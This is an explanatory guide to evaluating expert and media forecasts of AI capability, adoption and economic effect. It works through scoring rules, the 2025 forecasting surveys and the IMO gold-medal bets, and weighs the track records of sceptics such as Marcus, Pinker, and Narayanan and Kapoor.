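# How to judge expert and media forecasts of AI capability progress when making plans

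## What a forecast of AI capability says and how it is scored

A capability forecast is a dated claim about what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do. A forecaster might claim that by the end of next year at least one system will repair 90% of the software faults in a standard test set. Governments and companies use these forecasts to plan regulation, investment, training or security, especially when a decision takes years to carry out and AI may change a lot in the meantime. Many forecasts concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which researchers score AI systems, because anyone can look up the scores afterwards. Others concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has several competing definitions. A common one is AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people do.

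Six groups produce most of these forecasts:

- Sceptical commentators, among them academics, journalists and some AI researchers, argue from the faults of present systems that progress will slow or disappoint, often without a date or a probability.
- Company leaders name dates, often close ones: Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that some heads of leading AI laboratories place AGI one to four years away.
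- Trend analysts, at research groups such as Epoch AI and METR, measure something repeatedly, for example the best score on a benchmark, and extend the series forward.
- Modellers write down equations that link computing power, spending and research effort to capability, and derive a range of dates from them.
- Expert panels collect probabilities from people who build or study AI.
- Superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions, answer the same questions without a specialist's knowledge.

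### Capability, adoption and economic effect

People who disagree about where AI is going may be forecasting different things, and Sarma and colleagues trace much of the confusion to this. Language models drafted most of their report, and the research organisation RAND published it after its staff had checked the text. A new capability first exists somewhere, probably inside the company that developed it. Later, people build it into widely used products and routines, and later still it begins to have a measurable effect on productivity, employment or national security. A capability forecast is about what systems can do, an adoption forecast is about how many people use or pay for them, and a forecast of economic effect is about output, wages or jobs.

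The same person can forecast capability well and adoption badly. Around the turn of 2025 the AI Digest, an online publication, asked its followers for forecasts of the year ahead, and 421 people answered, most of them early in careers in AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their answers with what happened. The median capability forecast was very accurate on FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems. It put the best score at 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%. The median adoption forecast put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, three leading developers, at 16 billion dollars, just over half the actual 30.4 billion. Revenue counts as a measure of adoption because it reflects what customers buy, though prices also affect it.

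The survey had no question on productivity or jobs. The closest question was about what share of Americans would name computers or technological advance as the country's most important problem. The median forecast was 2%, and the result was about 0.6%. Some forecasters who predicted more than 5% expected AI's effects on the job market to alarm the public, but the poll showed no such alarm.

Sarma and colleagues give a plainer example of a claim about economic effect. An economist forecasts no major impact on labour until 2045, while a computer scientist forecasts AGI by 2030. Both may be right, because economic effects can lag behind capability. When American factories switched to electric power, productivity across the sector rose two to four decades after the first factories had adopted it. Software spreads faster than electric motors (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so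 that lag can't be applied to AI unchanged. There is still some lag, but its length is uncertain, and a capability forecast contains no information about it. The kind of claim a planner needs depends on the plan. A security agency has to watch capability, since a dangerous system can do harm before it is widely used. A ministry of education can wait for signs of economic effect and has more time to study them.

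### What makes a claim scorable

Every other AI paper, Epoch AI remarks, seems to open with some version of "AI progress has been fast". The sentence would pass in any newspaper, and no event could contradict it. To score a claim, a reader needs a date, a measure, a resolution rule (who settles the question, and on what evidence) and a probability or an interval. Turned into a question that someone could have answered at the start of 2025, the newspaper sentence might become:

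> Will results published by 31 December 2025 show that any AI system has scored at least 60% on OSWorld, a benchmark of 361 simple computer tasks? The best score now is 24.5%. The forecast probability is 50%.

The number roughly matches what the AI Digest's respondents expected, since their median forecast for that benchmark was 60%. The answer was yes. Even a question this clear can be hard to score. Epoch AI first gave the final OSWorld score as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, so a threshold of 70% would have produced a "no" and then a "yes" from the same source. Other questions in the survey had worse problems. The revenue question included a starting figure for OpenAI that was months out of date. The final score on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning problems, came from a run on only five of them. Another question concerned the level of risk that OpenAI would assign to its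 models' powers of persuasion, but OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025, so the question had no answer.

The July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading annual contest for pre-university mathematicians, showed how far the resolution rule can decide the outcome. Contestants face six problems, and about 8% win gold. Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced Google DeepMind's result on 21 July in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, and OpenAI also announced a result. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), both companies' experimental models had solved the same five problems, which was just enough for gold.

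Forecasters had bet for years, under different rules, on whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* gives the opposing probabilities that the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky published in early 2022, for an AI built before the contest and working under its time limits. That question resolved "yes". The prediction site Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025), which was limited to systems that some outsiders could already use, resolved "no" on 29 July. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), which requires an open-source system, stayed open, with an estimate of August 2026. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, a record of trades in a market with about a million dollars of volume, names two outside prize projects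 as the only judges of the result, and in its latest trades a "no" cost 99.9 cents on the dollar. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* also relies on named outside verifiers. A newspaper could truthfully have reported that forecasters got the Olympiad right, that they got it wrong, or that the matter was still open, depending on which question it cited.

### The scoring rules

Suppose a forecaster gives an event the probability $p$, and let $o$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is the squared gap between the two:

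$$B = (p - o)^2$$

Lower Brier scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 1, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. The score for a set of questions is the mean of the individual scores. Some publications add up the squared gaps for both "yes" and "no", which doubles every score, so it is worth checking the formula before comparing two Brier scores.

The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

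$$L = \begin{cases} -\ln p & \text{if the event happens} \\ -\ln (1-p) & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

A lower log score is again better, but the score has no upper limit. If a forecaster gives an event zero probability and it happens, their log score for that forecast is infinite, and their average stays infinite however accurate their later forecasts are.

Statisticians call both rules proper, which means that forecasters can expect their best score by stating what they really believe. For the Brier score the proof is short. Someone who believes that the probability is $q$ and announces $p$ expects to score

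$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

and the first term on the right disappears only when $p = q$. The other term, $q(1-q)$, remains however honest and skilful the forecaster is. It is large for events near 50% and tiny for events near 0% or 100%. A low Brier score may therefore mean only that the questions were easy, and scores from two different sets of questions say very little about which forecaster is better.

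Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. To measure it, one sorts a forecaster's answers into groups of similar probability and compares, in each group $k$, the average stated probability $\bar p_k$ with the share of events that happened, $\bar o_k$. With $n_k$ answers in the group and $N$ in all, a common summary is

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\left|\bar p_k - \bar o_k\right|$$

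Good calibration alone is easy to achieve. If 30% of the events on a list happen, a forecaster who gave every event a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts don't help distinguish the events that happen from the ones that don't.

Many capability forecasts concern a quantity, such as a benchmark score, and take the form of an interval from $l$ to $u$. Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the outcome $x$:

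$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\,l_i \le x_i \le u_i\,\right]$$

Each term in the sum equals 1 when the outcome falls inside the interval and 0 when it falls outside. For 90% intervals, $C$ should be near 0.9. Forecasters can get high coverage just by giving very wide intervals, so statisticians use an interval score, which adds the width $u - l$ to a penalty for misses. For a 90% interval, the penalty is 20 times the distance by which the outcome fell outside it.

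People rarely make their forecast ranges wide enough to be safe, though doing so is easy. Late in 2024 the security researcher Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website for 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030, given as 90% intervals instead of single numbers. *AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025) could show, before any outcome was known, that at least half of the answers to one question would be wrong. The question was what share of human participants the best AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest. A range of 0% to 100% was certain to be right, but readers gave ranges so narrow and scattered that no possible result lies inside more than half of them. If 90% intervals are well calibrated, about nine in ten should contain the result.

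When many forecasters miss on a single question, they are not necessarily overconfident, because well-calibrated people who read the same news can all miss together. But this should not happen on question after question, and Carlini found the same overconfidence throughout. He warns against it both in people who expect AGI to put everyone out of work and in people who think language models will never be useful. His respondents were volunteers, not a sample of experts. Still, a planner who receives a narrow 90% range from one person, enthusiast or sceptic, has good reason to widen it.

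The remaining yardstick is a baseline forecast, a simple rule such as "no change" or "the trend continues" that a forecaster should beat. If $E$ is the average error, on whatever scale, then

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{E_{\text{forecaster}}}{E_{\text{baseline}}}$$

A skill of 1 means a perfect forecast, 0 means the forecast was no more accurate than the simple rule, and a negative value means it was less accurate. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecasts for the four benchmarks scored in percent missed by 10 points on average. A forecast of "no change" would have missed by 30, even with the early results of OpenAI's o3 model as the starting point, so the skill is about 0.67. Most of that skill comes from two benchmarks on which scores rose sharply. But on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, the median forecast missed by 7.1 points and "no change" by 9.2.

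A forecast of "no change" is easy to beat in a field that moves as quickly as AI, and an extended trend is harder to beat. On revenue, a forecaster who knew the true figure for the end of 2024 (about 6.4 billion dollars) and tripled it would have predicted 19.2 billion, which is still far too low but closer than the median forecast. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, an analysis of a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, found that individual superforecasters and experts did not beat either "no change" or an extended trend on the questions with known outcomes. The comparison covers climate technology and nuclear weapons as well as AI, and many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which simple rules tend to predict well.

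### The Olympiad, worked through

The same tournament included a question about the year in which AI would win gold at the IMO. AI did so in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The scores below treat both figures as forecasts of a yes-or-no event and include a 50% guess for comparison.

| Forecast | Brier, gold won | Log, gold won | Brier, had gold not been won | Log, had gold not been won |
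|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2.3% | 0.95 | 3.77 | 0.0005 | 0.02 |
| Domain experts, 8.6% | 0.84 | 2.45 | 0.007 | 0.09 |
| A guess of 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

For the superforecasters, the Brier score is $(0.023 - 1)^2 = 0.95$ and the log score is $-\ln 0.023 = 3.77$. The two groups' Brier scores are almost equally bad, 0.12 apart and both near the worst possible score of 1. Their log scores are 1.32 apart, which is the logarithm of 3.7, the ratio of the experts' probability to the superforecasters'. At low probabilities, the gap in Brier scores depends on the difference between the two probabilities, here only 6.3 percentage points, while the gap in log scores depends on their ratio. A forecast of 0.1% would have had a Brier score of 0.998, hardly worse than the superforecasters', but a log score of 6.91.

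The log score suits a planner who needs to tell small probabilities apart, because preparing for a 9% risk may be worthwhile when preparing for a 2% risk is not. The Brier score penalizes a single very bad forecast in a long record less heavily. Under either score, this evidence doesn't show that the experts are better forecasters than the superforecasters. Someone who knew nothing and guessed 50% for everything would have beaten both groups here, and events with a true 2.3% chance still happen about one time in 43. One medal isn't enough to tell whether the real chance in 2022 was below about 5%, in which case the superforecasters made the better forecast and were unlucky, or higher, in which case the experts made the better one.

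By a rough calculation, it would take between 60 and 90 questions like this one to rank one group above the other at odds of 20 to 1. This assumes that the questions are independent and that one group's probability is always the true one. The gap in log scores would then grow in that group's favour by an average of 0.035 to 0.052 per question, and odds of 20 to 1 correspond to a gap of $\ln 20$, about 3.0. The tournament had produced 38 known outcomes across all its subjects, and the superforecasters and the experts were nearly identical in accuracy on them.

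Luck also played a part in the choice of contest problems. As Epoch AI points out, the five problems that the models solved happened to be no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any that AI had solved. Five solutions were just enough for gold, so with one more hard problem there might have been no gold that year, and the superforecasters' Brier score would then have been 0.0005.

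Christiano gave 8% to an AI winning an IMO gold medal by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%, which Christiano treated as exactly 16%. If it happened, Yudkowsky would gain $\log_2(0.16/0.08) = 1$ bit of "epistemic credit" from Christiano, which is a log-score gap in base 2. If it did not, Christiano would gain $\log_2(0.92/0.84)$, about an eighth of a bit. The unequal stakes are fair because the person who gives an event the lower probability expects to gain a little often and lose a lot rarely. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano called such updates slow going and wished for a larger portfolio of bets. He thought the question mostly tested one of his intuitions about a field in which he had never worked. He also wrote down beforehand that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. Few forecasters record in advance how a result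 would change their other beliefs, and doing so makes a forecast much more useful to anyone who has to revise a plan later.

### Traps in a track record

Too few questions have resolved, which is the most basic problem in judging forecasters, and for long-range claims about AI it can't be fixed quickly. Of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament, 134 still had no outcome when the Forecasting Research Institute reported, and the next batch resolves in 2030. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Studies that compare forecasters on ordinary questions use far more resolved questions. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) used 464 to test language models against top human forecasters. Karger, Bastani and colleagues, who built the forecasting test ForecastBench, used 200 to show that expert forecasters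 were more accurate than the best language model in their comparison. A commentator known for two or three famous calls has too short a record to separate skill from luck, whether those calls were right or wrong.

A long list of questions can also be shorter than it looks. Scores on the five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey tend to move together, and Epoch AI suggests that they may reflect a single underlying capability. One good model release lifts them all. A forecaster who expected a fast year will then be right five times for one reason, and a forecaster who expected a slow year wrong five times for one reason. If the errors on $n$ questions have an average correlation of $\rho$ with each other, the questions are worth about

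$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.5$, five questions are worth 1.7, and no number of further questions of the same kind would be worth more than 2. The way out is variety: questions from different years, and on subjects that do not all depend on the next model.

How accurate forecasts appear also depends heavily on who chose the claims and when. *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly exercise in grading public predictions, finds that those made about 2025 mostly overestimated AI. In the 2022 tournament, both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI on its benchmark questions. These results are compatible because, as the grader acknowledges, people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to be those who expect something impressive, whereas the tournament's organisers put the same questions to everyone. Advocates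 of either side can compile genuine, embarrassing quotations from the other, so the evidence that counts is a list of predictions that somebody fixed before the outcomes were known and then scored in full, including the misses.

Loose wording lets forecasters who grade themselves be generous. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* was to resolve "yes" if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded, so Yudkowsky could in principle have declared his own victory. Christiano, who had given the lower probability, confirmed the result, which is much better evidence than a claim of victory from Yudkowsky would have been. Yudkowsky had also narrowed his claim. When he learned that the official challenge required an open-source system, he wrote that he would stand by 16% only for the technical capability existing by the end of 2025. Without that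 change, the results of July 2025 would not have counted in his favour. He made it publicly, years before the contest, so it was not an excuse made after the results.

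## How sceptical arguments work and how they have fared

Few sceptics attach a probability to what they write about AI, and many give no date, so nobody can compute a Brier score for them. They do give reasons, though, and a reader can work out what ought to happen if a reason is sound and then check whether it did. Most sceptical commentary rests on one of four:

- Today's method of building AI has a built-in limit.
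- Intelligence is not a single quantity that can keep growing.
- Organisations take decades to make full use of a new technology, however capable it is.
- People who forecast rapid progress gain from the forecast.

A reader can accept one of these sceptical arguments and reject the rest. Some have fared so much better than others that a reader could defend either "the sceptics were right" or "the sceptics were wrong" as a description of the last two years.

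### A limit built into the method

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, is the best-known proponent of this argument, and headlines about AI "hitting a wall" often draw on it. Language models learn by adjusting billions of internal numbers until they predict text well. Marcus holds that a network trained this way handles cases that resemble its training examples but becomes unreliable on unfamiliar ones. He bases this on an analysis he made in 1998. In his view, more data makes fewer cases unfamiliar but does not remove the weakness.

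Marcus's early 2026 essay, *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, includes a list of problems with language models that he had drafted the summer before. According to the list, they invent facts, play illegal moves in chess, stumble over puzzles about cause and effect, and cannot judge how likely their own beliefs are to be true. He wrote that expecting all of this to be fixed within 24 to 36 months "beggars belief". In February 2025 he had already declared, in the title of a commentary, that "pure scaling", meaning larger models and more training data, "has failed to produce AGI". The commentary, Marcus (2025), *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, puts the money invested on the premise at about half a trillion dollars. In an interview by Hoffmann, *Not on the Best Path*, he says that language models have reached a "point of diminishing returns".

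If the limit exists, larger models should keep failing on problems unlike any in their training data, even as their scores on familiar ones rise. If a model solves a problem nobody had solved before, that is strong evidence against the limit, because the training data cannot have contained the answer. Marcus allowed an exception for work in which a computer can generate and check practice material in bulk, and gave apprentice-level coding as his example.

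The argument has a bigger gap for planners, because a limit on one method limits AI only if developers have no other method. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, counts four sources of progress: initial training on huge amounts of text, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), letting a model compute for longer before it answers, and software that lets it act in many steps. All four have kept working. By pure scaling, Marcus means only the initial training. He may be right that it would never have produced AGI alone, but a ministry that had planned for a standstill on that basis would still have made a bad mistake.

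### Intelligence as a set of separate abilities

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, objects to the idea that intelligence is a single scale running from animals through dull and clever humans to superintelligent machines. In a 2022 debate on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, he wrote that only someone who thinks intelligence is "some all-powerful elixir" would care whether the best automated driver could also babysit. In September 2026 he described any intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that has to learn about the world through observation and experiment. On this view, a drug company can't find a safe medicine by computation alone, however clever its software, because somebody still has to run the trials.

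Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, an essay from late 2026, applies the objection to trend lines. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had compared OpenAI's early model GPT-2 to a preschool child and GPT-4 to a smart high-school pupil, and extended the line to AGI by 2027. The essay argues that school grades measure a distance only if children develop along one dimension between preschool and high school. Intelligence tests do tend to agree with one another, but Experimental History's *Infinite midwit*, also from 2026, attributes this to the tests themselves, which contain only problems with checkable answers and so can only find the kind of intelligence that solves such problems.

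*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, an academic version of the sceptical argument, models general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of surroundings, which no single number can capture without some arbitrary choice. If that is right, AI systems should surpass people in some fields and lag behind them in others, and even within one field they should mix real insight with errors that few humans would make. This pattern should also persist as AI improves. It would count against the model if AI's weakest abilities steadily caught up until people no longer did better at any ordinary task.

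None of this implies slow progress. A security agency that worries about AI systems breaking into computer networks has no reason to worry less because the same systems are bad at looking after children.

### Slow adoption of capable systems

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread the way electricity and other general technologies did. Firms have to reorganise work around a new tool before they benefit from it, and laws and habits change at their own pace, so a jump in capability speeds up adoption less than one would think. They expect transformative effects on the economy and society to be "slow (on the timescale of decades)", as quoted in *2025 in AI predictions*.

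That is a forecast of adoption and economic effect, and almost no benchmark result could refute it. The commentator Richard Hanania made the same distinction in November 2026. He wrote that people who predicted that AI would get much better very fast "have clearly been correct", but he asked of others who had predicted that it would transform the world: "Where is the growth? The job loss?"

A forecast of "decades" can't be proved wrong soon, and the words "transformative" and "slow" have no clear threshold. The same collection of predictions includes similar claims that people will be able to score. Guive Assadi gave less than a 30% chance that American unemployment would exceed 10% for any six-month span in the following five years. Matthew Barnett expects that the American economy won't grow by more than 15% in any year up to 2029, although he also expects *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely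 rapid AI progress, to look roughly correct until about 2029.

### An interest in hype

When Jacob Coxon, a junior researcher, resigned from Anthropic in 2026, he accused the company of gambling with people's lives. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade above 10%. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball complains that journalists reported both statements and hardly asked where they came from. He argues that the industry "has been permitted to set the terms of debate", and that enthusiasts and alarmists both advertise the power of its product. Marcus similarly argues that predictions of imminent AGI gave the companies free publicity and helped persuade governments to covet the technology.

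In *Nobel Prizes and The AI Hype Hall of Fame*, Marcus quotes failed predictions as examples of hype. In 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would outdo radiologists within five years and that medical schools should stop training them. In 2019, Elon Musk was "very confident" that Tesla would have robotaxis the next year.

If self-interest explains the forecasts, people who profit from AI should overshoot more than people who don't. Todd found that, over the 18 months to October 2026, company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, though only by a little, and that nearly everyone else expected less progress than happened. The argument therefore justifies a fairly small discount on company leaders' forecasts, but it isn't itself a basis for a forecast. Even without statements by interested parties, the evidence from this period pointed to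 fast progress. Interests also don't all favour predicting fast progress. Coxon gave up his job, Hinton left Google so that he could speak more freely, and a commentator famous for doubt has an audience to keep.

### The record on capability

The table collects claims about capability and economic effect from both sides of the argument. *2025 in AI predictions* graded the claims that came due in 2025, except for Jessica Taylor's, which she graded herself.

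| Claim | Side | Deadline | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus: no system will solve more than 4 of the Marcus–Brundage tasks | Sceptical | End of 2025 | Right |
| Taylor: some puzzle that is easy for humans, close to one she named, will stay unsolved | Sceptical | End of 2025 | Wrong |
| Marcus: language models' faults will not all disappear | Sceptical | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 | Open |
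| Marcus: household robots will be "all demo and very little product" | Sceptical | End of 2026 | Open, with no threshold |
| Experimental History: the hole in AI's abilities "shows no signs of shrinking" | Sceptical | None | Too vague |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: transformative effects will take decades | Sceptical | None | Too early |
| Aidan McLau: 60% chance that AI solves a Millennium Prize problem | Enthusiastic | End of 2025 | Wrong, by about nine months |
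| A commentator called kimmonismus: an AI agent will replace half of white-collar jobs | Enthusiastic | Six months from early 2025 | Wrong |

Marcus publishes predictions every year, and the best of them are as precise as forecasting tournament questions. The Marcus–Brundage tasks are a list that he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage compiled for a bet about the end of 2027. By the end of 2025, AI could perhaps do the reading comprehension task, but no system could do any four of the tasks. His claim about robots is so much looser that if a manufacturer delivers 5,000 of them by 31 December, both he and the manufacturer could say they were right. His claim about language models' faults is safer than it sounds, because it will be true if even one fault remains.

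Marcus's worst call was about mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said AI-based "world-class mathematicians" would probably emerge within a year. Todd recalls that Marcus called this "pure fantasy". Zvi reports in *AI #189* that by October 2026 AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and OpenAI had published solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics.

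Scoring the exchange is harder than it looks. Schmidt never defined "world-class", and his year ran out in July 2026, while the Navier–Stokes solution came in September. Neither man gave a number, but suppose that "likely" meant 70% and "pure fantasy" meant 2%:

| How the question resolves | Schmidt's log score | Marcus's log score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.36 | 3.91 |
| No, because the decisive results came after July 2026 | 1.20 | 0.02 |

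For planning, how far off a forecast was in time matters more than whether the event met the deadline. Marcus wins easily if the deadline is applied strictly, but anyone who had planned on his judgement would have been unprepared when the change arrived about two months late. Schmidt's forecast was at worst a few months early, while "pure fantasy" would suggest to most readers a wait of many years. The same reasoning makes McLau's miss, which gives him a Brier score of 0.36, less serious.

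Pinker seldom predicts a specific event, so judging his record on capability is mostly a matter of interpretation. By Aaronson's account of the 2022 debate, Pinker, Marcus and two other scholars were more struck by the blunders of GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, while Aaronson and the blogger Scott Alexander were more struck by its abilities. For example, GPT-3 failed to say how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to the two already there. Alexander expected larger models to get such questions right and, by his account, Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4 got them right. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that models could not work out that a person alive in the morning and in the evening was alive in the afternoon, and he wrote, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Nobody can score that forecast, because he did not say what quantity would have to grow.

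Alexander picked these remarks to win an argument, and they are not a full list of Pinker's predictions. Pinker partly conceded the point in the 2022 debate, writing that the new models had refuted his intuitions about what such a network can do.

### The record on adoption and economic effect

The sceptics have done much better on the economy. In 2025 most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and none has appeared. Those who expected AI to replace office workers en masse within months were far off.

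AI did affect growth through spending on data centres. Fortune (2025) reported a calculation by the economist Torsten Slok that this spending contributed as much to American growth in the first half of 2025 as consumer spending did. The contribution came from constructing buildings and buying chips, so it would show up even if the finished systems were useless. Some sceptics took it as a sign of a bubble. François Chollet, an AI researcher, suggested 2026, with a question mark, as the year the bubble would burst. He added, "What cannot go on forever eventually stops," which is true of every bubble and so doesn't help anyone make plans.

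AI adoption has been faster than most forecasters expected. They predicted that AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Todd reports that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic reached 100 billion dollars by July 2026. But AI still assists with only a small share of work, and its effect on the wider economy remains about as small as sceptics said it would be.

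Sceptics have been right so far about AI's economic effect, but this was the easy part of their forecast to get right. The lack of a large effect to date is weaker evidence about the long run than Hanania's questions suggest. Suppose one camp expects transformation around 2030 and another expects it to take decades. The first might have given a 90% chance of no large effect by late 2026, and the second 99%. The observation favours the second camp by a factor of only $0.99/0.90 = 1.1$, which would raise an evenly divided person's confidence in that camp's view from 50% to about 52%.

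### Pinker and Alexander, autumn 2026

On 20 September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate on the dangers of AI. Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He wrote that debates reward put-downs and that bets should be "over verifiable predictions, not audience persuasion". He stood by his view that most AI doom scenarios are "preposterous". According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, he also admitted underestimating how capable language models would become. Alexander answered with his own open letter, and Pinker replied at much greater length on 23 November.

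Part of the dispute is about the word "intelligence". Pinker says that his opponents treat intelligence as "a quantity of power" that leads from animals up to omniscience. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that his argument requires only a level above the human one, not omniscience. He cites a 2017 joke paper which "proves" that machines can never be larger than people because size has many dimensions, such as height and width, even though a cruise ship is clearly bigger than a person. Alexander's argument is stronger, since a word with vague boundaries can still apply to clear cases. But plans should not depend on this dispute, because no observation could settle it.

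Whether AI abilities rise together is a question that data can answer. In people, scores on different mental tests correlate, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. Sarah Constantin pointed out during the 2022 debate, as Aaronson reports, that Pinker himself had defended the statistical validity of *g*. Hanania has suggested that long arguments about *g* may have primed people to see one scale that runs across species and machines. Alexander cites research that finds a common factor in rats and primates, and a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto that finds one in AI systems. The underlying model is

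$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j g_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the score of system $i$ on benchmark $j$ relative to the average system, $g_i$ is the system's general ability, $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the benchmark depends on it, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is whatever is left over. According to Alexander, the single factor explains about 80% of the variation in scores.

This is good evidence that AI systems improve across the board. It does not refute the claim that their abilities are uneven. Imagine three generations of a system that score 60, 120 and 240 in mathematics and 10, 20 and 40 at running a small business, with human experts at 100 in both. One factor explains all the variation, yet the latest system is far above the experts in mathematics and far below them in business. Alexander answers the point about unevenness separately: if improvement continues, even the weakest abilities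 will pass the human level in the end. In the example this takes two more doublings. The disagreement then comes down to how fast the weakest abilities are growing, which researchers can measure, though an index that averages over many benchmarks will hide it. (Whether benchmark scores carry over to practical work at all is a further question.)

Alexander treats continued improvement as the default. He accepts that progress will level off some day, but he sees no compelling argument for placing the ceiling at any particular height, least of all just below human ability. That is a fair reply to anyone who predicts a wall without giving a reason. It also weakens the case for being certain that improvement will continue, because someone who doesn't know where the ceiling is must allow some chance that it is near.

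Pinker's most useful empirical point is that knowledge of the world comes only from observation and experiment. If he is right, AI should advance fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and more slowly where checking it requires a clinical trial or a field test. The mathematical results of 2026 fit this prediction as well as they fit Alexander's, because proofs don't require experiments. Progress in medicine or robotics would distinguish the two views much better.

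Neither Pinker's nor Alexander's position on extinction can be scored as it stands. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) notes that Alexander has put the risk at between one in five and one in three without giving a date. Pinker's own word, "preposterous", comes with neither a date nor a number. Pinker does hold *AI 2027*, which Alexander co-wrote, to the year in its title, though he acknowledges that Alexander and his co-authors called 2027 their single most likely year and that their medians were later.

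Pinker's older complaint, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), is that people who fear AI build long chains of reasoning from "one dubious assumption after another". If a chain has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before, the chance that all five are true is only $0.8^5 = 33\%$. This counts heavily against any single detailed story, but less against the general conclusion, because other chains may also lead to it.

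Pinker asked for verifiable predictions, which are easy to write. Alexander could bet that OpenAI's next major model will outscore GPT-6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Pinker could bet that at the end of 2028 there will still be a task that most office workers can finish in an afternoon but no AI system can do. Both men might win, and they disagree less about capability over the next few years than their tone suggests.

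### What an argument adds to a trend line

A trend line doesn't show what would end the trend. Extending it assumes that whatever drove the trend will continue, and if that cause fails, the data will show it only after several disappointing results. A sceptical argument can identify a cause that might fail, which helps a planner decide what to watch. Marcus's argument is a reason to watch how models do on problems with no close precedent, Pinker's to watch fields that depend on slow experiments, and Narayanan and Kapoor's to watch whether firms are reorganising work or only buying subscriptions.

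To affect a plan, the argument has to change the chance of a break within the period that the plan covers. If that chance is $h$ in each year, the trend survives $n$ years with probability

$$P = (1-h)^n$$

If a trend has a 5% chance of breaking each year, it has an 81% chance of lasting four years. At 20% a year, that chance falls to 41%. A sceptic who persuades a planner to move from 5% to 20% therefore roughly halves the planner's confidence in the trend, but doing so takes a reason to expect a break soon. The defect that Marcus identified in 1998 was present in every year in which AI improved, so it gives little reason to expect progress to stop next year. A shortage of something that progress consumes, such as money or electric power, would be a better reason, because planners can estimate when it will start to slow progress.

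Most sceptical writing offers no forecast of its own. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* quotes Marcus's response to Coxon in September 2026, "I happen to disagree with him around timing", but Marcus did not say what timing he would expect. The closest he comes is a remark in his essay from early 2026 that "10-20 years" would not be long to prepare, which is more a concession for the sake of argument than a forecast. Talking Points Memo defends the omission, arguing that nobody has a framework for assigning probabilities to such events. That may be a good reason to distrust a precise figure such as 27%, but planners still have to choose, because a government that spends nothing on a risk is acting as though the probability were low.

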